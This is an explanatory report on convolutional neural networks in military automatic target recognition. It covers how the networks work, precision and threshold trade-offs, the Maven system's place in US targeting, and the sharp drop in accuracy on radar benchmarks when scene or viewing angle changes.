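# Convolutional neural networks in military automatic target recognition: reliance, adversarial risks and grounds for trust

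## What is automatic target recognition, and how does a convolutional network do it?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels objects of military interest, such as tanks, missile launchers and ships, in sensor data. The data usually come from a camera or imaging radar on an aircraft, drone, satellite or missile. Research on ATR goes back to the 1970s. Since the mid-2010s, much of it has relied on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models that slide small learned filters over a picture and combine the filters' responses in layers.

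ATR systems differ in how much they leave to people. A missile seeker in the last phase of flight picks out its target with no human check. Other systems pass their results to a person. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls this aided target recognition, in which the machine's function is to reduce the operator's workload. Much of this work is sensor triage, in which software selects and orders the images or video that a person looks at. The person still makes the decision, but may never see an object that the software passes over.

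*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes an early triage system for radar images. At the time, seven image analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report. With SAIP, two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five minutes of receiving the data. Analysis had to be faster because drones were expected to collect so much imagery. Planners expected the radar on a single Global Hawk to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day at one-metre resolution. A similar need lies behind today's Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for viewing AI detections and planning strikes.

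Automatic target recognition is hard because targets are rare and the same target can look very different from one image to the next. Most of any image is clutter, a word *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) uses for real objects, such as trees, buildings and cars, that the sensor records but nobody is looking for. A tank has a different shape from the side than from the front, and its turret can point in any direction. An image's operating conditions are its viewing angle, weather, background, sensor and target variant, and a recogniser that works under one set of conditions may fail under another.

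### Three kinds of image

Visible-light cameras produce the pictures that people read most easily, but they need daylight and clear air. Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night. Their pictures look roughly like photographs, but Dudgeon and Lacoss point out that a tank can be hotter or colder than the ground around it, so the same tank may appear bright in one image and dark in another.

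Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses and records the echoes, by day or night and through cloud. A longer antenna gives a sharper picture, but according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite using a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna some 4,250 m long to resolve detail of 10 m. SAR instead combines the echoes that a short antenna gathers along its flight path, as if they had come from one very long antenna. The result looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph in which brightness shows the strength of the echo. According to a NASA guide to reading radar images, calm water and other smooth surfaces look black because the pulse bounces away from the sensor, while rough surfaces look bright. The radar also places objects by their distance from it, so the top of a tall object can appear on top of its neighbours, an effect called layover. The grain,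 or speckle, arises because many small reflectors share one pixel and their echoes reinforce or cancel each other.

Even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect radar most strongly, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey of the field. A person who has learned what a tank looks like in one radar image may therefore not recognise it in another. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SAIPAS*, a study of attacks on radar recognisers, that people who use SAR images are therefore likely to depend on algorithms to interpret them.

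### From templates to learned networks

The first generations of ATR software used explicit knowledge of physics and statistics. In SAIP, for example, a first stage compared the brightness of each spot with its surroundings and cut out a small image, called an image chip, around anything that stood out. A second stage measured each candidate's length, width and similar features and discarded the unlikely ones. A third compared each remaining chip with stored templates, 72 for each type of vehicle, or one for every five degrees of rotation. It chose the type whose template differed least from the chip, pixel by pixel, or "unknown" if no template was close enough.

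An engineer could often work out why such a system failed. Novak and colleagues built their T-72 templates from one tank and tested them on two others. At the finest ordinary resolution, the software declared 39 of 255 images unknown for the tank with fuel drums on its rear, but only 4 of 251 for the tank without side skirts.

Other designers tried to predict where a gun, a turret or a hull should appear and then searched for those parts. Radar researchers also tried many mathematical summaries of the image, which *Fusing Deep Learning and Sparse Coding for SAR ATR* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2019) catalogues. In nearly all of this work, people had to decide in advance which properties of the image mattered. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, were among the researchers who instead trained a CNN to learn them.

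Dudgeon and Lacoss listed neural networks as an approach to automatic target recognition in 1993. They also identified the difficulty of getting good performance over the whole range of targets and backgrounds from limited training data. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 2010s brought more computing power, better optimisation methods and the example of large-scale learning on ordinary photographs.

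### Step by step through a CNN

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one per pixel if it is greyscale and three per pixel (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products.

A 3 × 3 filter in which every row is (−1, 0, 1) gives a positive result at a vertical edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. When the filter is laid over a patch in which every row is (10, 10, 90), each row gives (−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 90) = 80, and the three rows add up to 240. Reversing each row to (90, 10, 10) changes the result to −240. On a uniform patch, the left and right columns cancel, and the result is 0. Adding 50 to every pixel of the original patch still gives 240, because the result depends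 only on the difference between the left and right columns. In an infrared image, the left edge of a hot tank would give a positive number and the left edge of a cold tank a negative one.

The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum, until it has covered the picture. The results form a new grid, the feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a 5 × 5 filter on a 32 × 32 pixel colour image. The filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, plus one constant that the network adds to each sum. It fits into 28 positions across and 28 down (32 − 5 + 1 = 28), so the feature map has 784 entries, all calculated with the same 76 numbers. This reuse is the main way a CNN reduces the number of weights it has to learn. A layer that connected each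 output to every pixel would need 3,072 weights for a single output, and would have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture.

Next, the network replaces every negative number with zero. The −240 above becomes 0, so the network needs a second filter, with the signs reversed, to register edges that run from bright to dark. Many networks then apply pooling, which shrinks the map. A common version keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, so a 28 × 28 map becomes 14 × 14. Pooling loses the exact position of the edge, but it also makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object.

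A layer normally has many filters, each of which produces its own map. Filters in the second layer run over the whole stack of maps from the first, so they respond to combinations of edges, and filters in the third layer respond to combinations of those. Li and colleagues report that first-layer filters often detect edges at various angles and contrasts of colour, while deeper filters, which are harder to interpret, tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

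The last layer outputs one score for each class. Suppose an image chip scores 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "clutter". The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by their total. The shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software then compares the top share with a threshold, so it would flag a tank at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

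That top share commonly serves as the model's confidence score for its answer. A confidence score of 0.84 need not mean that the model is right 84 times out of 100. Doubling all three class scores, to 8, 4 and 2, leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged but raises the share for "tank" to 0.98. Only a comparison with known answers can establish how often a model is right when its confidence score is 0.98. Softmax shares also always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so an object unlike anything in the training data still gets a full set of shares, and sometimes a high one. SAIP gave its analysts a confidence value too, but calculated it from the mismatch between chip and template, so confidence scores from different systems need not mean the same thing.

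### How training sets the filters

A CNN learns its filters from images that people have labelled. The weights start as random numbers. The training program runs the network on each image and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the answer was. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the share that the network gave to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the object was a tank and 2.17 if it was a truck.

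Course notes from Stanford's *CS231n: Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the network as a single differentiable function from pixels to scores. Because the function is differentiable, a procedure called backpropagation can work backwards from the loss through the layers and calculate how a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training images. If an edge filter like the one above helps to lower the loss, training will tend to produce something like it.

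The loss depends on the network's answer and the correct label, and has no term for turrets, gun barrels or tracks. Suppose every tank in a training set stood on grass and every truck on tarmac. A network that had learned to tell grass from tarmac would reach as low a loss as one that had learned to tell tanks from trucks, and it would do just as well on test images from the same collection. The mistake would appear only in images that broke this pattern, such as one of a tank on a road. Zhou and colleagues suggest that radar models do worse when operating conditions change partly because they rely on correlations of this kind, which hold within one dataset but not elsewhere. This reliance also matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer.

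Engineers can influence which features a network learns. For some recent radar networks, they have built knowledge of how metal surfaces scatter radio waves into the network or added it to the training signal. Larger and more varied datasets also make accidental cues less reliable. These measures narrow the choice of features, but they do not guarantee that the network learns the ones a trained analyst would name.

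### Classifiers, detectors and their errors

The network described so far is a classifier, which takes an image chip and returns a label. A detector also locates the object in the image, usually by drawing a box around it. Some detectors first propose regions that might hold an object and then label each one; others predict boxes and labels in a single pass, which is generally faster. Older ATR papers often use "detection" more narrowly, to mean only the first rough search before any labelling. The difference matters for triage because even a good classifier is of little use if the stage before it never cuts out the right chip.

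A decision whether to flag something has four possible outcomes. The software can flag a real target (a hit), pass over a real target (a miss), flag a non-target (a false alarm) or pass over a non-target (a correct rejection). In the SAIP test, Novak and colleagues showed the software vehicles of types it had templates for, and two other types, a Humvee and an M35 truck, which it should have called unknown. If any named vehicle type counts as a flag, their results at the finest ordinary resolution were as follows.

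| | Flagged as a target | Declared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Target vehicles (1,527 images) | 1,472 hits | 55 misses |
| Other vehicles (499 images) | 61 false alarms | 438 correct rejections |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real targets that the software flags (1,472 of 1,527, or 96.4%). The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags (61 of 499, or 12.2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets (1,472 of 1,533, or 96.0%). The software gave four of the 1,472 detected targets the wrong vehicle name, but none of these measures counts that as an error.

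Precision describes the flags an analyst sees, and it depends heavily on how common targets are. In this test, targets outnumbered the other vehicles three to one. If both rates stayed the same but only 10 of 1,000 candidates were targets, the software would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 121 of the other 990, and precision would fall to roughly 7%. The example is somewhat harsh, because military trucks resemble targets more than trees do. Still, a precision figure from a test set means little without the proportion of targets in it. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is worse, because software that flagged nothing would score 99% on those 1,000 candidates.

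Lowering the threshold catches more targets but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is incomplete without its false-alarm rate. Papers on detectors often report mean average precision instead, which averages precision over all detection rates and then over the classes. A predicted box normally counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by at least a set amount.

### Transformers

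According to Li and colleagues, CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have done so since 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 × 16 pixels in a well-known early design, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, compares the patches and mixes information between them in proportions it calculates separately for each image. A CNN's filters, by contrast, keep the same weights for every image once training ends, and each covers only a small neighbourhood. After two layers of 5 × 5 filters without pooling, a single value depends on only 9 × 9 pixels. A CNN may therefore not combine information from the bow and stern of a large ship until much deeper in the network, whereas a transformer can do so in its first layer.

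Many current vision models use transformers or mix the two designs. Radar work has adopted transformers less fully. Among the SAR detectors of 2024 and 2025 that Zhou and colleagues compare, several still use ResNet-50, a standard CNN, while one uses a vision transformer and another combines a transformer with ResNet-50. Transformers for target recognition can learn from the same labelled images, through the same small corrections to their weights. Because the loss doesn't require them to use features of the target, such as a turret, they can also rely on the background, such as grass.

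## Where do these classifiers sit in military sensor pipelines today?

The best-known military use of such models is Maven, an American effort whose name now covers two products. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs computer-vision models under the name NGA Maven. The data company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows detections from those models on a map with many other kinds of data and lets staff plan strikes from the same screen. Officials and reporters often say only "Maven", so people sometimes cite a figure for one product as a figure for the other.

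### How Project Maven split in two

The Defense Department launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts use the drone footage it was collecting over the Middle East (Defense One, 2022). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the military had more cameras in the air over Iraq and Afghanistan than trained people to watch the video. Some drones filmed around the clock, and nobody reviewed their footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

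In 2022 the Biden administration divided the work on Project Maven. NGA took the vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. NGA's part became a program of record on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). A program of record is a formal acquisition program with its own place in the defence budget.

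The ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a program of record by the end of September. He also moved its administration and oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for NGA's own Maven program, but that she planned to check. If she is right, NGA will still train the detectors, while the AI office runs the software many people use to see the results.

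It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) mentions the directive but not whether it was completed. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November because President Trump had told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). Feinberg had written that the new status would create "clear lines of accountability". In late November, Pentagon spokespersons declined to tell Vincent who was directing the program.

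### One image, from satellite to strike

Before a satellite can photograph a missile launcher parked beside a wood, someone has to point it there. NGA directs satellite collection around the clock, and it says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it also uses its models to alert the people and systems that collect imagery. Earlier detections can therefore influence which places a satellite photographs next.

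The scene is too large for a network to process whole, so software normally cuts it into tiles. A detector searches each tile and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the software calculates each box's position on the map. One such tool, Broad Area Search-Targeting, covers hundreds of kilometres at once, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an Army account. If the launcher's score falls below the threshold, it goes unreported unless another source reveals it.

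If the score is high enough, a yellow box appears around the launcher on a user's screen. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, publicly demonstrated the next step, moving an object from the map into a targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

An analyst must check whether the label is right, which CSIS calls quick and straightforward. The analyst can compare the picture with other evidence in the platform. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and draws on more now. A radar image or an intercepted message might confirm that the object is a launcher, show that it is a timber lorry, or reveal a second launcher that the detector missed.

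Staff must still nominate a confirmed launcher for approval as a target, and some targets need a further review. In a January 2023 exercise, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and Central Command showed that they could complete a Sensitive Target Approval and Review within two hours while working from separate places. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the launcher. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the constraints that users compare. These constraints concern the weapon and don't test whether the object is really a launcher.

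Finally, a user can order the strike in the same interface and watch the result through drone or satellite feeds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET). The person who approves the strike may look at the image again, but in these accounts only the validation step is meant to check the label against the picture. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the platform went from proposing targets for human review to "doing targeting off of it".

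This arrangement mainly lets fewer people do more. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS, CSET and NGA's then director have repeated the comparison, which CSET traces to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). The comparison is based on exercises by one corps and measures efficiency. CSIS also says that the platform can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it offers no error rates to support that.

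Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). If a cell of 20 people split those decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What the threshold hides

The threshold determines which errors reach the analyst. Suppose a detector produces 1,000,000 image chips, 200 of which contain targets. The rates below are invented and are not measurements of Maven.

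| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Targets shown to the analyst | 180 | 140 |
| False alarms shown to the analyst | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 15% | 58% |
| Targets never shown | 20 | 60 |

Overloaded headquarters want the software because it saves analysts so much time. At 30 seconds per chip, one analyst would need more than 8,300 hours to look at every chip, or about four years of full-time work. The lower threshold cuts this to just under ten hours, and the higher one cuts it to two hours.

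The higher threshold will probably seem better to the analyst, because more than half of its flags are real, while about six in seven are false at the lower one. But the higher threshold misses three times as many targets. Moving to the lower threshold finds 40 more targets and adds about 900 false alarms, or between 22 and 23 for each extra target. That might be worthwhile in a search for ballistic missile launchers but a waste of time in a count of supply trucks.

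An analyst who reviews only flagged chips can count the false alarms but not the misses. With the lower threshold, 20 targets remain among 998,820 unflagged chips, or about one in 50,000. Someone who checked 10,000 of those chips at random would find no targets about four times in five, and might wrongly conclude that the detector misses nothing.

NGA analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with help from computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. The agency's director told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026) that the volume of data it takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If the images stay similar and the threshold stays the same, three times as many images will produce three times as many false alarms. NGA would then need more analysts, a better model or a higher threshold,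 or its analysts would have to spend less time on each flag.

In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, spoke of sifting through millions of detections a day (MeriTalk, 2025; the published quotation has "detectors", evidently meaning detections). At five seconds each, a million detections would take one person nearly 1,400 hours. People can't inspect them all carefully, which creates a strong incentive to have more software screen them first.

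### Language models that read the detections

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, now do some of that reading. They can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, whom CSIS cites from Manson's book. In an example Palantir gave in March 2026, detections from an outside vision system entered the Smart System, and users could then ask an AI agent about them in ordinary language. In another, an agent received detections from drones and recommended what to do next. The platform can also search intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

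A vision error can spread further this way. If the detector misclassifies three timber lorries as launchers, an analyst looking at the map sees three boxes with lorries in them, and may notice that the confidence scores are low. A summary might include only the claim that three launchers have appeared north of the river since last week. A planner who reads it has no image to check, and another model may use it to draft a plan.

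If something in the background at that site triggers a false detection, the detector may repeat the mistake every day. A model that looks for patterns could then treat a week of these errors as repeated confirmation of a lasting deployment, even though they share one cause. A missed target can also lead to a mistaken report that an area is quiet.

This is an inference from how the tools connect, and neither CSIS nor Breaking Defense reports a case of it. The risk would be much smaller if the language models received only detections that an analyst had confirmed, or if every statement in a summary linked to its source image. Neither account says whether Maven does either.

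The public record is also unclear about which language model does what. CSIS names Anthropic's Claude as the model behind these functions, and cites reports that the military used it through the platform in the war with Iran. But Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in response the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Trump told agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In June 2026, Stanley told a court that xAI's Grok was running in the Smart System for targeting, intelligence and other work, and credited it with helping to strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. He made the statement to support the government's case against a lawsuit that could close a power plant serving xAI, and Air Force Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that he did not explain how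 operators had used Grok.

By Stanley's account, users process nearly two billion tokens, or short pieces of text, each day on the top-secret network alone. Breaking Defense reports a wartime peak of about 20 billion a day. Neither figure measures how much of the text came from image detections.

### Are the fielded detectors CNNs?

Public sources do not confirm whether Maven uses CNNs. NGA says its models find and identify objects in images and video, but does not name their architecture. CSIS refers only to computer-vision models. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says the platform uses CNN-based vision, but gives no source.

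The evidence for CNNs is therefore circumstantial. Project Maven began in 2017, when CNNs dominated computer vision, so its early detectors were very probably CNNs. This is weaker evidence about the models used in 2026, because transformers have since taken over much of the field and NGA has had years to replace its networks. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier AI models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), and called on industry to supply them. The current models are most likely a mixture of CNNs, transformers and hybrids. NGA has a standard information sheet for the models it accredits, and publishing even a line on architecture from each would help settle the question.

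Experiments on CNNs are therefore indirect evidence about Maven. They are more informative about weaknesses that come from the training images or the loss function, which a transformer can share, than about attacks that exploit the details of one network.

### How many people use it, and for what

In May 2025 Whitworth said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 software tools. CSIS gives the same number of users for the Smart System and estimates that it will have roughly 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the total at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Doubling every six months from 20,000 in May 2025 would give about 50,000 in January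 and 127,000 in September, so Palantir's claim is roughly consistent with Mazol's figures. All of these numbers come from Palantir or its customer.

The Marine Corps has since widened access to the Maven Smart System again. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, from 1 October 2026, commands can give authorised personnel accounts on any network they are cleared to use. The earlier licence covered only certain units and one secret-level network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines used the platform in the month before an August training summit.

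Many Maven users may never look at a detection. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Marines now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application, and that Stanley said in September the platform was also taking on logistics, readiness and budget data. The user count is therefore a poor measure of how many decisions depend on an image classifier.

The same caution applies to the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used the Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This is consistent with a separate CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, the platform identified the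 most important targets and helped to choose weapons.

The platform's role in the campaign is well documented, but none of these accounts gives the number of the 13,000 targets that its vision models detected first. Planners may have had fixed sites such as headquarters and airfields on a list for years. At least some of the information was old, since Breaking Defense attributes the first-day strike on a school, which killed at least 175 people, to reportedly outdated intelligence. CSIS calls the opening day a tenfold increase on what was possible before the Smart System, but gives no figure for the earlier period. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor. A former senior official who had watched Stanley's demonstration told DefenseScoop that AI "isn't" running the war, although viewers would conclude that it was.

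### Allies, rivals and weapons

NATO bought its own version of the Smart System in March 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. The American platform helps staff clear intelligence for release, then automatically sends it to partner networks. According to CSIS, this could speed up a slow process. It could also send a mistaken label to an ally with less access to the original image.

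In October 2026, two writers for the Chinese military's newspaper discussed Maven's use in the war in Ukraine in China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). Citing foreign media, they write that American forces combined reconnaissance data on the war, removed sensitive details and gave allies the locations of Russian artillery, supply and command posts. They add that the Americans used the experience to improve their algorithms.

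NGA says it intends to supply vision models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems, which may put some of them much closer to a weapon. An error rate that is tolerable in a triage tool may be unacceptable in a weapon's seeker. A false alarm in triage takes up perhaps 30 seconds of an analyst's time, but the same error in a weapon that picks its own target in the last phase of flight could send it into the wrong vehicle, with nobody able to reject the label.

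The Chinese writers also say that tests and operations have shown Maven's recognition to be markedly less accurate under strong electronic interference, among city buildings and against camouflage and decoys. They give no measurements, and they have an obvious interest in reporting an opponent's failings. But a recogniser trained on a limited set of images would be expected to struggle with such changes in operating conditions.

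## How accurate are they when nobody is trying to fool them?

On the benchmark used in most published radar work, the best networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of test images. The few public figures for software in military trials and operations range from about 25% to 80%. These tests used different sensors and objects, and perhaps different definitions of "accuracy", so their results can't be compared directly. But researchers have also varied one condition at a time on newer radar images, and found that a single change can make a network lose most of its accuracy, even when no opponent is trying to fool it.

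### The MSTAR benchmark

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. An airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories recorded them at a resolution of 0.3 m. The standard test covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. More than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a newer dataset.

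In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 image chips taken with the radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal, and is tested on 3,203 chips taken at 15°. Both sets cover nearly the full circle around each vehicle, in almost identical steps. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that both sets also contain the same individual vehicles, in the same configuration and parked in the same places. A test chip is therefore nearly a repeat of a training chip. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, scored 99.1% on this test with ConvNeXt, a modern CNN.

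MSTAR also has harder tests, known as extended operating conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes one that trains on four types of vehicle at 17° and tests on them at 30°, and another that uses different versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. Many algorithms now have little room left to improve on the popular versions of these tests too, according to Liu and colleagues. But most of the public images come from a single grassy site, so none of these tests measures accuracy in a town or a wood.

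### Scoring well with the vehicle removed

Shaya also trained and tested the network on chips with the vehicle removed. Setting the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 chip to zero left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still classified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Radar researchers have known about this problem since 2004, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several older recognition methods also exploited the ground in MSTAR. The likely cause is how the original team collected the images. Pictures of one vehicle type often all share the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), so a network can learn which patch of ground goes with which vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) identifies a second cue,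 the ratio of the target's brightness to the clutter's, which follows similar curves in the training and test images. Varying that ratio at random can make networks rely less on the clutter, but large networks still learn from it.

The experiment with blanked-out vehicles shows that the background carries enough information to identify most of them, but a network trained on whole chips may not use that information. The vehicle would also be enough, since Shaya's network scored 98.5% when given only the central 64 × 64 pixels.

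Better evidence comes from networks trained on whole chips and then tested on altered ones. In an experiment by Belloni and colleagues that Shaya recounts, removing the clutter cut a network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while masking the vehicle cut it to 27%. Some of the fall after removing the clutter may have come from the blank surroundings, which were absent from the training images. Geng and colleagues instead swapped in clutter from elsewhere, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%. So it seems that networks trained in the ordinary way depend on the ground around the vehicle, and that MSTAR scores overstate how well they would recognise the same tank in a different field.

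### What happens when conditions change

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands. They count 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this total includes every image twice, in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

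They then trained ten models, including CNNs, transformers and networks designed for radar, and changed one condition at a time between training and testing.

| What changed between training and testing | Accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of all images) | 76–96% |
| Frequency band | 61–89% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 49–85% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 22–43% |
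| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 13–34% |
| Direction of view, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 15–29% |

Even the top row somewhat overstates accuracy, because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The best models handle a new frequency band or polarisation fairly well, but none can handle a new scene or a large change of angle. Liu and colleagues write that they have found no good method for either.

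To study the change of scene more closely, Shaya trained a network on open ground. It scored 96.8% on held-out images from the same scenes, so it had enough training data for those, but only 22.8% on images from the city, factory and woodland scenes. When Shaya trained and tested it on only a square around each vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network.

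But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from ground still in the picture, because the square measured 80 × 80 pixels and a typical vehicle's box only 45 × 45. The vehicles themselves also look different in the harder scenes, where buildings block part of the echo and nearby trees add echoes of their own.

Pre-training on more radar images didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched ConvNeXt on whole MSTAR chips but beat it by six points when the vehicle was missing, so it was better at using the background. It scored only 16.8% on the new scenes. Shaya tested one such model with one training recipe, and a different recipe might do better.

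MSTAR's two-degree gap in viewing angle is small compared with the gaps tested in ATRNet-STAR. With the amount of training data held fixed, average accuracy on ATRNet-STAR was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over two or three training angles did not help. ATRNet-STAR has no gaps smaller than 15°, so it can't be used to measure how quickly accuracy starts to fall.

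An army normally has many pictures of some vehicles and very few of others. Shaya imitated this by giving 30 of the 40 types training images at both 15° and 60°, and the other ten types images at 15° only. At 60°, the network correctly identified the 30 well-covered types 68.6% of the time and the other ten only 9.0% of the time. It had scored 22.4% when no type had training images at 60°. It labeled nearly 90% of the pictures of the ten types as one of the 30. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the look of a steep-angle image as a sign that it showed one of the 30. If military systems behave the same way, they will most often misidentify the vehicles that an opponent has kept out of sight.

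These figures don't predict how accurately the software would identify tanks. Telling apart 40 civilian vehicles, 13 of them cars, is harder than telling apart ten military ones, and many of the errors may be between similar models that no analyst would care about. A triage tool that mislabelled a tank would still have shown it to an analyst. Liu and colleagues also tested detectors, and the best score for mean average precision fell from 95.5% to 37.2% when the scene changed. But a detection counted as correct only if the vehicle type was also right, so that score doesn't measure how often the software missed a vehicle altogether.

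### Figures from the field

Maven first went into operation in December 2017, on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. It identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% of the time just over a week in, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. The new location had more scrub and fewer buildings, as well as animals that some of the training videos lacked. The team revised the software six times in about eight days.

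The improvement suggests that a little local data can raise accuracy considerably. However, the software scored 80% just after its makers had adjusted it to one place, and its accuracy might be closer to 60% in the first few days somewhere else.

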